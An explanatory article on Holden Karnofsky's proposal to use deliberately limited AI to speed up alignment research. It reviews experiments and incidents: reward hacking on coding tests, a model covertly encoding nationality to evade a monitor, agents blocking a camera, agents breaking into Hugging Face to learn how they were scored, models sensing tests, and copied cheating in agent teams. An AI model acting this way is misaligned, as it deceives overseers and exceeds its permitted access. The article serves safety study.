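# Karnofsky's "limited AI" hope: AI too constrained to take over but able to speed up safety research

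## What Karnofsky proposed

Limited AI is a proposal for reducing the risk that advanced AI systems take control of the world. Developers would begin with systems whose aims, abilities or knowledge were deliberately restricted, and use them to work out how to make unrestricted systems safe. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the idea in 2022 in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Alignment here means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Limited AI was one of three hopes he described in the post, and he presented none of them as a finished plan. The difficulty is that restrictions that make a system safer will often make it less useful too, and alignment research is hard.

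### The problem behind it

A modern AI system is usually a neural network, a vast set of numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple units. Developers give the network a task, score its attempts and adjust the connections to make better attempts more likely. After enough trial and error, the network does the task well. Nobody has written down how it does so, and researchers who look inside find mostly numbers.

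Karnofsky worries that sufficiently capable systems produced this way will have aims, including some that nobody intended. He uses "aim" in the thin sense in which a chess program aims at checkmate, by calculating and planning towards it. Unintended aims can arise because the people scoring a system's answers make mistakes. When they reward a wrong answer that they believe is right, they may accidentally train the system to deceive them. If such a system were also powerful enough, the result could be takeover, in which AI systems rather than humans control what happens in the world. Karnofsky does not think this requires superhuman intelligence, since systems of roughly human ability that work throughout the economy and can copy themselves might come to outnumber people.

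Tests can fail to distinguish a system that behaves well from one that is good at appearing to. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he was unusually good at hiding it. Karnofsky also describes the King Lear problem, in which good behavior under supervision may reveal little about how a system would behave once its supervisor has given up power. Nobody can run a clean test of this by giving an AI control of the world.

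Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose analysis of takeover risk Karnofsky builds on, compares this predicament to that of an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire an adult to run the company, manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would make. There are no CVs or references, so the child has to judge applicants by an interview or work trial that the child designs. All the applicants have reason to interview well, but only some are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who want to please the child in the short run even at the child's long-term expense, or schemers, who want the money and power for themselves.

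Each of Karnofsky's three hopes corresponds to a way for the child to handle hiring someone to run the company. The first is digital neuroscience, his name for reading and perhaps editing what goes on inside an AI system. In the analogy, the child can read the applicants' minds. The second is limited AI, which corresponds to restricting the authority or knowledge of whoever gets the job while still keeping the company running. The third is AI checks and balances, in which AI systems critique, audit and supervise one another. This corresponds to the applicants assessing each other, so that the child only has to verify basic facts.

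### The argument for limited AI

Karnofsky starts by comparing two ways developers might train a coding system. They could reward it for writing whatever code a particular human would write in the same situation, or for writing whatever code achieves some goal, including code better than any human could produce. He thinks goal-directed training tends to produce dangerous ambition because it encourages the system to do whatever works, while imitation is much less likely to produce surprises. He guesses that in a competitive world people will get more done with goal-directed systems, but imitation might work better at first, or developers might keep using it for safety as long as they can.

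The case for limited AI then comes to four claims (the numbering is not his):

1. Some limits take away an AI system's motive for takeover, or its means.
2. AI systems under those limits can still do large amounts of safety research.
3. That research makes less limited systems safe.
4. Developers stay with limited systems until it does.

Karnofsky also considers limits other than imitation. A myopic system, whose aims extend only a few hours ahead, would gain nothing by behaving well now in order to seize power later. An unambitious system could satisfy its odd aims without taking control of much. Either limit would weaken the motive for a takeover. A system with narrow abilities might instead lack the means, for example if it could help with alignment research but knew too little about human psychology to manipulate anyone.

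Karnofsky gives less support to the claim that systems like these could do enough research. In the Cold Takes post he mostly offers it as a possibility, and adds that developers might combine many weak systems into a team much stronger than any member. In a longer article from August 2022, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, he finds it imaginable that limited systems could produce unexpected insights about alignment if developers train them on "a mature research process in this area", which people would first have to build.

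Even very productive research might not fully solve the problem. Karnofsky distinguishes AI systems that are safe only because other systems and human supervisors keep them in check from "decisively" aligned systems, which pose no threat of disempowering anyone. He hopes that capable AI will at some point help create decisively aligned systems. Otherwise, developers would have to use each generation of AI to train a slightly more capable one many times over, and the checks could fail each time.

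Karnofsky acknowledges the danger that a system able to do a great deal of alignment research might also do a great deal of research on making AI bigger and more capable. The leading developers would therefore also have to put safety research ahead of the race for more powerful models until they could make those models safe.

Karnofsky suggests that limited systems could also create convincing demonstrations of the risks, or find and patch security holes that a dangerous AI would otherwise exploit. These uses could help even if alignment research went slowly. Good evidence of danger gives a developer grounds to argue that the whole industry should slow down, and patched software leaves fewer openings for a hostile AI, no matter who built that AI.

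### How likely he thought it was

Karnofsky gave no probability that limited AI would work. In the Cold Takes post he guesses that people will eventually be able to build very powerful AIs whose limits make them relatively safe, but that AIs without such limits will eventually be more powerful. Much then depends on caution, and he considers it "very hard to predict how much caution the world will have". He was more definite about digital neuroscience. He gave roughly even odds that, if advanced AI was less than a decade away, people would be able to tell whether a system is deceptive or has strange aims.

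In the August 2022 article, he considered limited AI in a more difficult situation. An imaginary company, Magma, has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year, meaning, roughly, AI that can automate scientific and technological progress and greatly speed it up. Magma has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such a system. If Magma deploys its own, it may cause an AI takeover, which Karnofsky calls action risk, but if it holds back, a less careful company may cause one, which he calls inaction risk.

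Magma might train myopic systems. It might train systems that lack situational awareness, meaning they don't know that they are AIs, how they are trained or whether they are being tested. Or it might reward plans for looking sensible to a human reviewer and ignore how they turn out. Karnofsky thinks limited systems could conceivably achieve everything Magma needs. "This doesn't seem super likely to me," he writes, but if it happened, things could go well almost regardless of the other difficulties.

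This is consistent with the Cold Takes post, because powerful limited AI may eventually be possible but come too late for a company with two years at most. Magma also needs much more than alignment research, because it has to stop other developers from causing the catastrophe it has avoided. In the article, Karnofsky also proposes using limited systems in checks-and-balances arrangements, and he treats whether those arrangements would work as one of the main open questions. On the overall outcome, he says only that he has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of takeover in this scenario under 10% or over 90%.

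### Tool AI, the proposal of 2012

Karnofsky had made a similar proposal ten years earlier, when he was at GiveWell and assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the theory of "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are reasonably compatible with what humans want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score best by some measure. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool displays the result, along with likely consequences and alternatives, and leaves the decision to the user. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver into taking it.

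Karnofsky thought an artificial general intelligence that ran as a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. He thought it might even help so much with designing Friendly AI that all previous theory on the subject would become moot. His proposal already contained the idea that a safer kind of AI could solve the safety problem for a more dangerous kind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that showing someone a plan is simple to describe in English but not to program. A program that selects an explanation has to model the reader and rank explanations by some criterion, and a slightly wrong criterion can produce manipulation. If the program ranks explanations by how good the eventual outcome is, for instance, it may tell the user something false that leads to a good outcome. Users may also be unable to check the program's output. If a tool recommended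 a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, perhaps no one could confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen objects that tools will lose to agents. Part of the argument is economic. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast, so traders have a strong reason to remove the human. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to spend on a calculation and which outside resources to consult. And since an agent can always decline to act, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

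Limited AI only has to be good enough at one job for a limited time. The best limited system does not have to outperform the best unlimited one. By 2022 Karnofsky expected unlimited systems to be more capable eventually, which is why so much of his case depends on caution.

By 2022 he also had a different kind of software in mind. In 2012 he argued that programmers could separate a program's calculations from their execution and leave out the execution, so that it would be a mistake to speak of the program as wanting anything. His 2022 post is about neural networks, which nobody writes line by line and which may pick up unintended aims in training. Displaying an answer instead of acting on it offers less protection if a system with such aims chose the answer. The limits he lists in 2022 therefore cover a system's aims and abilities as well as whether it may act.

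### What he has said since

In his 2023 essay "Success without dignity", Karnofsky discussed how humanity might handle AI badly and still avoid disaster. He returned to the argument in July 2025 in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He imagines a period when AI systems are at roughly human level. He points out that many people would like to rule the world, but most never try because they can't, and do useful work instead. He suggests that AIs at that level might be similar. With fairly simple precautions, a few months of their labour could amount to thousands or even millions of person-years of work on alignment, risk assessment and detecting dangerous AI.

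Here, as in the limited-AI argument, systems that are safe enough come first, and the research then comes from them. But these systems are safe because they are too weak to take over and may have little drive to, not because anyone has deliberately limited them.

Karnofsky used to assume that companies would train AI on long, open-ended tasks, such as making money by any means, and reward it according to the result. He thought this was the most likely way to produce systems that seek power. But most training had used short tasks with results that are easy to check, and developers had made more progress with them than he would have guessed. He now thought such training might be enough to produce AI capable of doing AI research, without giving it any desire to take over the world. If so, developers would be limiting AI in one way because it was convenient, whether or not they wanted the limit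 for safety. He was not confident of this, because he expected the tasks to grow longer, and some models had already learned to fake success on coding tasks. He did not know how that habit would generalise.

Karnofsky said companies were concentrating on coding and AI research because they wanted to automate their own work. An AI with those skills is well suited to making the next AI more capable, which makes the danger he had conceded in 2022 look larger.

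He had also become more pessimistic about how cautiously people would handle AI. In 2023 governments and company heads seemed to be taking the risks seriously, but since then even moderate attempts at regulation had met with intense hostility. When asked to rate humanity's handling of AI from 0 to 10, he answered "pretty close to a 0". He still gave roughly even odds of a good outcome if the recklessness continued.

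By then Karnofsky had joined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models; his wife is its president and one of its founders. In February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic 2026). Karnofsky led the work on it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. According to GovAI, Anthropic reasons that a company that slows down alone will fall behind and let less responsible developers take the lead.

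Karnofsky had made a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that too many developers have no wish to slow down, so one company's withdrawal would mostly please its rivals. This is a difficulty for a plan in which the leading developers stick to limited AI until they know how to make stronger AI safe. If none of them can wait alone without falling behind, they need a reason to all wait, and Karnofsky said in the same interview that getting the risk really low would take rules that everyone has to follow.

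## Four ways to limit an AI, and whether training produces them

Imitation, myopia and lack of ambition limit an AI system's aims, while narrowness limits its abilities. Developers can test fairly directly whether a model knows some branch of biology, but they have no comparable test for its aims. Training doesn't set aims directly either. It rewards behavior, and several different aims could produce the same behavior, so a developer might train a system in a short-sighted way and still not get a short-sighted system.

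### Imitation and process-based training

Of Karnofsky's two coding tasks, writing whatever achieves some goal gives an AI more freedom than writing what a particular human would write. Suppose a developer wants a program to run faster. A system trained on the goal might find a better algorithm, or it might tamper with the timer. If nobody notices the tampering, training reinforces it just as it would reinforce the better algorithm. A system trained to imitate an honest engineer gets no reward for tampering, because the engineer wouldn't do it. It also gets no reward for a better algorithm that the engineer would never have thought of.

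Process-based training is a looser restriction. A human reviewer rewards plans for looking sensible, whatever their results, and can approve ideas that they couldn't have come up with themselves. Karnofsky argues that this kind of training leaves a system much less to manipulate. A system rewarded for results can manipulate anything that affects the measured result, including the test software, the records and the people who report what happened, while one rewarded for approval can cheat only by influencing the person reading its plan. A bad plan can still persuade that person, but one reader is easier to protect than everything a plan might affect.

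Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not have wanted. It seems to get worse as tasks get longer. *SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between how well coding agents' code appeared to work and how well it actually worked. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks that took under 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks that took over 25,000. More capable models did less reward hacking but still did some. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training directly on the reward raised the score the agents could see, but did not improve their performance on hidden safety objectives and sometimes made it worse. One cause, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is that a reward for the final state leaves the steps before it unconstrained.

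The most direct test of Karnofsky's idea comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined approval of this kind with myopic training. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each action with the rewards that come after it as well as the immediate one:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later terms and puts a single one in their place:

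rₜ + Aₜ

The new term, A, is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The system can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

The researchers tried this in three environments they designed to encourage cheating over several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on the tests' correctness but not their thoroughness. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

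In another environment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never mentioned nationality, but it learned to signal it through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the model wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

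The monitor may not have caused the ordinary model to conceal nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view and push in a second box for extra reward. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera, but fully myopic agents did not.

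MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could look at the expected answers and write code that simply prints them. The system also still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its actions. And the overseer must judge the plan itself rather than its results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on letting a frozen model finish the job and scoring its decision. Approval then carried information about results, and the trained model learned to cheat again by passing nationality to the frozen model through the tone of its summaries.

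MONA also limits performance. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that looked like a blunder to experts. Farquhar and colleagues say a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because no overseer would have seen the point of it. They think systems trained with MONA could still exceed human performance, and go further than imitation allows, but they did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. For those, they thought developers should rely first on better monitoring.

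An overseer for a powerful system will probably have to be partly automated, and there is less evidence on how MONA works with that kind of overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath 2026) started from the original project's released data for the camera game. With ordinary training, a neural network cheated in 91.5% of games. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the job as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to tell intended behavior from cheating. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated but did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath thinks it hadn't learned enough. An agent that fails at most of what it tries may not have learned to cheat yet, so this result is weak evidence that learned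 overseers are safe.

### Myopia

MONA is a training method, whereas Karnofsky's myopic system is an AI whose aims actually cover only the near future. Such a system would have no reason to wait for a later reward, because it wouldn't care about anything that far ahead. If its aims were reliably this short-term, that would remove much of the King Lear problem.

The strength of the effect depends on how quickly a reward loses value with delay. Suppose an AI halves the value of a reward for each hour it has to wait. A reward 24 hours away is then worth 1/2²⁴ of the same reward now. If the AI gives something up by behaving well today, tomorrow's reward has to be about 17 million times as large as what it gave up to make that worthwhile. For a reward a week away, the multiple has 51 digits, so a long deception would almost never be worthwhile.

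The same AI needs a reward only twice as large as what it gives up if the reward arrives within an hour. Myopia therefore does little to prevent harm that is rewarded quickly, such as breaking into the computer that assigns the score. Lengthening the horizon makes a system more useful but gives it more opportunity to cheat. In the camera game, agents with longer horizons performed better up to a point, then began to block the camera. When the overseer's judgment was poor, agents needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. A developer with an unreliable overseer will therefore be tempted to lengthen the horizon when the limit is most needed.

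It is also unclear whether short-sighted training produces short-sighted aims. Language models first learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive to learn multi-step cheating strategies but can't guarantee that a system won't pursue one. If earlier training has given a model something like a character, the model may act on it even when later training doesn't reward doing so.

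An incident in July 2026 shows how much damage AIs can do in pursuit of a fairly immediate aim. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, most of them from the evaluation organization METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They still tried to get a passing score, and their main motive for the break-in seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat.

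None of this required a plan to take over the world, or any aim beyond the test. A myopic agent could have had the same motive if its horizon included its own score. But the incident does not show whether these agents were myopic. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own next reward. But some of those agents had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training.

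### Unambitious aims

The Cold Takes post says little about unambitious systems except that they could satisfy even unintended aims fairly easily. The idea is attractive because developers would only need to keep the aims modest, even if they didn't get them right.

As a rough calculation, suppose an AI can get 99% of what it wants by doing its job, while a successful takeover would get it everything it wants and a failed one would leave it with nothing. It does better on average by attempting a takeover only if the chance of success is above 99%. For an AI that gets just 1% of what it wants by doing its job, the threshold is 1%. Unambitious aims would therefore help most while humans still had a reasonable chance of stopping a takeover. They would help much less against a system that was almost certain to win, unless it was already fully satisfied. Even then, it might want to make sure that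 nobody took away what it had.

Risk aversion would work similarly. An AI that strongly preferred a modest, certain gain to a gamble on a huge one would turn down takeover attempts that a bolder AI with the same aims would make. Developers might be able to secure its cooperation by reliably giving it small amounts of whatever it wanted. They would need to know roughly what that was, and the AI would need to believe they would deliver it.

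Another approach is to limit how hard a system pursues its goal. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts with a range of actions thought to be fairly safe, such as those a human might take, and the probability of each. It ranks them by how well they would serve the goal, then chooses at random from the best 1%, say, instead of taking the very best. No action can then be more than 100 times as likely as it was at the start. If a human would do something catastrophic once in a million times, the quantilizer will do it at most once in 10,000. This guarantee doesn't require knowing which actions are catastrophic, but it depends on how safe the starting range is, and it would still allow one catastrophe over 10,000 choices.

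Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to go further and build a system with no aims of its own. He and his colleagues call it Scientist AI and describe it in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. Scientist AI is meant to help human researchers, including AI safety researchers, and to act as a guardrail by estimating whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, also in 2025, to pursue the idea.

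The proposal by Bengio and his colleagues resembles the tool AI that Karnofsky described in 2012 and has a similar purpose. But it includes a way to train a neural network to behave like a tool, so it at least addresses the problem that unintended aims can arise in training. A user could still turn the finished system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers.

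### Narrow abilities

Karnofsky's example of a narrow system is one that knows too little about human psychology to manipulate anyone. A lack of situational awareness would also help, because a system that doesn't know it is in training can't take that into account when it plans. A system limited in either way could have terrible aims and still be fairly safe, as long as a takeover would require the abilities it lacks and it can't acquire them.

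Leaving material out of the training data is the obvious method, and it can work well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They wanted the models not to know biology that might help someone make a biological weapon, and used harmless but related knowledge as a stand-in. They used a list of technical terms to flag suspect documents. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents, between 8% and 10% of the data. In the other version, a second program checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

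The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without multiple-choice clues, but did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects other than biology. Developers more often train a model on everything and then try to suppress the dangerous parts, but further training can usually undo the suppression within a few hundred steps. The filtered models' ignorance lasted through 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still not much training, and that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage many more.

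The protection fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summaries. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up, stopped this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together. An AI with a search engine can look up much of what its developers left out. Limits on situational awareness could fail in the same way, since a capable model might work out from its instructions or the oddness of its task that someone is testing it.

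Karnofsky's own example would be harder to achieve than the one in the experiment. Knowledge about pathogens is concentrated in a small share of documents, many of which contain distinctive words. Knowledge of how people think and what persuades them is spread across novels, news reports, advice columns and forum arguments, and removing it would probably leave little of a language model's training data. A system that learned only from code and mathematics might come closer to Karnofsky's example, if it could still follow its instructions.

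Filtering also appears to remove knowledge better than it removes tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other researchers' earlier experiments, in which models trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works better on facts about pathogens because those facts are precise and come from few documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

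Training on a narrow task doesn't necessarily produce a narrow system. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already had broad abilities, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. Afterwards, its answers on subjects unrelated to code included dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave answers like these about a fifth of the time, while the original model never did.

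The flawed code alone did not cause this. When the researchers used the same code but had the user ask for insecure examples for a computer-security class, the broader change did not appear. The model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the code and applied it elsewhere. This is a problem for a developer who takes a general model, trains it intensively on one part of safety research and assumes its behavior has changed only there. It doesn't count against leaving knowledge out from the start, as the *Deep Ignorance* experiments did.

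## Combining limited AIs with one another and with the other two hopes

An AI under strict limits may be too weak to do much alignment research alone. Karnofsky hoped developers could get more out of such systems by combining them into teams and using them alongside digital neuroscience and AI checks and balances.

### Amplification

Amplification means combining many weaker AIs so that together they do what none could do alone. The example in the Cold Takes post is a team of AIs that writes software. One AI works slowly and might consider hundreds of possibilities for a single line of code. A second AI learns to imitate the first one's choices quickly, without repeating the analysis. Other AIs summarize the analysis and assign parts of the task to different members.

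Training the fast AI to imitate the slow one helps because imitation takes less computation than search. If the slow AI weighs 300 options for every line, it makes 300,000 assessments to write a 1,000-line program. The fast AI skips them all, though it will probably make more mistakes, especially on unfamiliar kinds of code. Developers could then have the slow AI start from the fast one's suggestions, and train a new fast AI on the improved results. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess through a similar loop, in which a search through possible moves improved on a neural network's choices and the network learned to predict what the search would choose.

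Karnofsky concedes that the team might also be more dangerous than any of its members. Limiting each member doesn't guarantee that the team is limited. Even if each member's goals extend only an hour ahead, a coordinating AI can write a week-long plan, and the others can carry it out as long as each earns its reward for the next step. The team can also combine narrow abilities, such as one AI's understanding of network security and another's understanding of how people respond to emails.

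Members can also pass each other information that humans don't notice, as happened in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. A developer who has tested every member separately therefore still has to test them together.

### Digital neuroscience

Developers could more easily trust a limited AI, or a team of them, if they could see what was going on inside. Karnofsky describes several possible outcomes for research into AI systems' inner workings. If it fails, these systems will remain about as hard to understand as human brains, and nobody will have anything like a lie detector for them. If it achieves basic mind-reading, researchers could tell whether a system's internal beliefs contradict its statements, or whether it has some strange aim. This would warn them of a problem, though they might not know how to fix it.

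Advanced mind-reading would let researchers follow a system's reasoning in detail, work out how an unwanted aim arose and make small adjustments until it was gone. They might also learn to edit the network directly, without further trial and error. Karnofsky gave roughly even odds of reaching the basic level of mind-reading in under a decade, and expected people to get at least that far given several decades. He thought the more ambitious outcomes were less likely, but definitely possible.

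Limited AI could help with this work. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that lacks situational awareness and works only on narrow problems, such as reverse-engineering another AI's internal state. Researchers could check some of its answers by experiment. For example, if the system identifies part of a network as representing a particular idea, they could change that part and see whether the network's behavior changes as predicted.

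Decoding could also show whether a limit holds. An AI that cares only about the next hour may behave exactly like one waiting for a chance to seize power next year. But the waiting AI has to represent that later opportunity internally, and good enough decoding might detect it.

Researchers at Anthropic have tried something like this for situational awareness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a copy of a model to describe in words the numbers from partway through the model's calculation. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate, on the theory that a description good enough to recover the numbers must capture much of what they encode.

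Anthropic's summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the descriptions showed signs that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations. These results matter to a developer who relies on an AI being ignorant of its situation. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but the measured rate fell when the researchers made their tests more realistic, as it should if it tracks suspicion.

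Finding a model's aims is harder. Anthropic's researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe. AI auditors then tried to discover the motivation without seeing the training data. They succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the new method, and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other tools for looking inside the model. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) summarizes an earlier exercise of this kind, in which a team with access to the training data found the hidden objective, while a team that could only use the model in the ordinary way did not.

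An auditor that misses a hidden motive about 86% of the time can raise an alarm but can't offer much reassurance. If a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has such a motive, an audit that finds nothing should lower that only to about 46%, even if the auditor never gives false alarms. False alarms are likely, because the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Anthropic says its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The decoder also differs from the narrow helper Karnofsky had in mind, since it begins as a copy of the model under study, with all that model's abilities.

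The more ambitious goal of fully understanding how neural networks work now gets less attention. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on this goal but has shifted towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

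Developers with better decoders would be tempted to train AIs against whatever the decoders find. But penalizing an AI whenever its internal state looks dishonest might teach it to disguise that state. Karnofsky therefore suggests that a decoding method might be much more useful for testing AIs than for training them.

### AI checks and balances

Karnofsky's simplest example of one AI checking another is a system that finds and patches security holes. A general-purpose AI with unintended aims might notice a hole and keep quiet about it, because many holes are useless until someone combines them with others. A specialist that developers reward only for finding and patching holes has much less reason to keep quiet, because reporting the hole earns it more reward than almost anything else it could do, and it performs very badly if it reports nothing.

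Using several specialists would strengthen the effect, especially if each had to find holes that the others had missed. If four other systems each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a particular hole, all four would miss it only 24% of the time. An AI that kept the hole secret to use later would therefore probably lose both the secret and the reward for reporting it. Copies of a single model would give less protection, because they would tend to miss the same holes.

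The same approach could work for other kinds of checking. While one AI tries to give answers that people rate highly, an auditor AI could earn its reward by showing that a highly rated answer is misleading. The auditor wouldn't have to be smarter than the AI it was checking. If it "thinks like" that AI, it might recognize a trick that no human would.

An AI critic may have its own reasons to keep quiet. Karnofsky imagines an AI proposing a plan that would end with AIs in control. A critic notices the danger, but also realizes that the AIs in charge afterwards could reward it for staying silent. A critic that cared only about the near future would have little reason to stay silent, since the reward would come too late to matter to it. Limited AI could therefore be useful as a critic even if it can't do much research itself.

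The critic would still have to understand the plan well enough to see the danger. A more capable AI might exploit the critic's limits to deceive it, or make it hard for humans to tell whether the critic's objections were sound. Karnofsky also acknowledges that powerful AIs with short horizons may be hard to build.

### Disputes and collusion

Humans have to decide what to do when one AI accuses another. Some accusations are easy to check. If an AI says a certain input makes another system misbehave, someone can try the input. A claim that a long, technical plan has a subtle flaw is much harder to check, especially if the AI that wrote the plan has a persuasive answer. In terms of Cotra's analogy, the eight-year-old hears one adult accuse another of lying and the other deny it, and may not be able to follow either argument.

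Karnofsky thinks checks could still be useful even if people are poor judges. Some AIs might raise alarms so rarely and reliably that a single warning would justify stopping. Developers could also use large numbers of less reliable AIs and become more cautious as more of them objected. If the AIs' disputes became impossible to follow, that would be good evidence of a serious problem, though it wouldn't show which AI to believe.

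His other main worry is collusion. AIs might send each other messages that humans can't detect or decipher, and find ways to make their promises credible. They might not even need to communicate if they all wanted AIs in general to receive as much reward as possible, because each could then help the others take control without any promise of repayment. An AI that wanted reward only for itself would have more reason to expose the others.

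Karnofsky replies that developers could make the AIs different from one another by varying their size, knowledge, rewards and which other systems they can inspect. Some could have the limits he describes. A powerful AI would then have to deceive or win over many systems whose responses it couldn't easily predict. He argues that even a small increase in the chance of getting caught could make deception much less attractive. That depends on supervisors rarely penalizing honest work by mistake, because an AI that expects a penalty either way has less reason to be honest. He regards it as a major open question whether collusion would defeat the whole approach.

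### Imitation without collusion

A group of AIs can also go wrong without making any deal. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Their instructions were to report any task they couldn't complete as specified and not to write code specially to get past a test, so they could pass the faulty test only by cheating.

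Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions, where code that passed the tests was marked "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout, so testing the agents one at a time would have been very misleading about how they behaved in a team.

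Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied cheats. Agents may have taken the label as permission, since they copied the same cheat less often when it was labeled "rejected". The record also showed them how to pass a test that honest code couldn't, and most agents copied even a cheat labeled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

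The cheat also spread through networks of 256 agents where no work was labeled "accepted". Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, and Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

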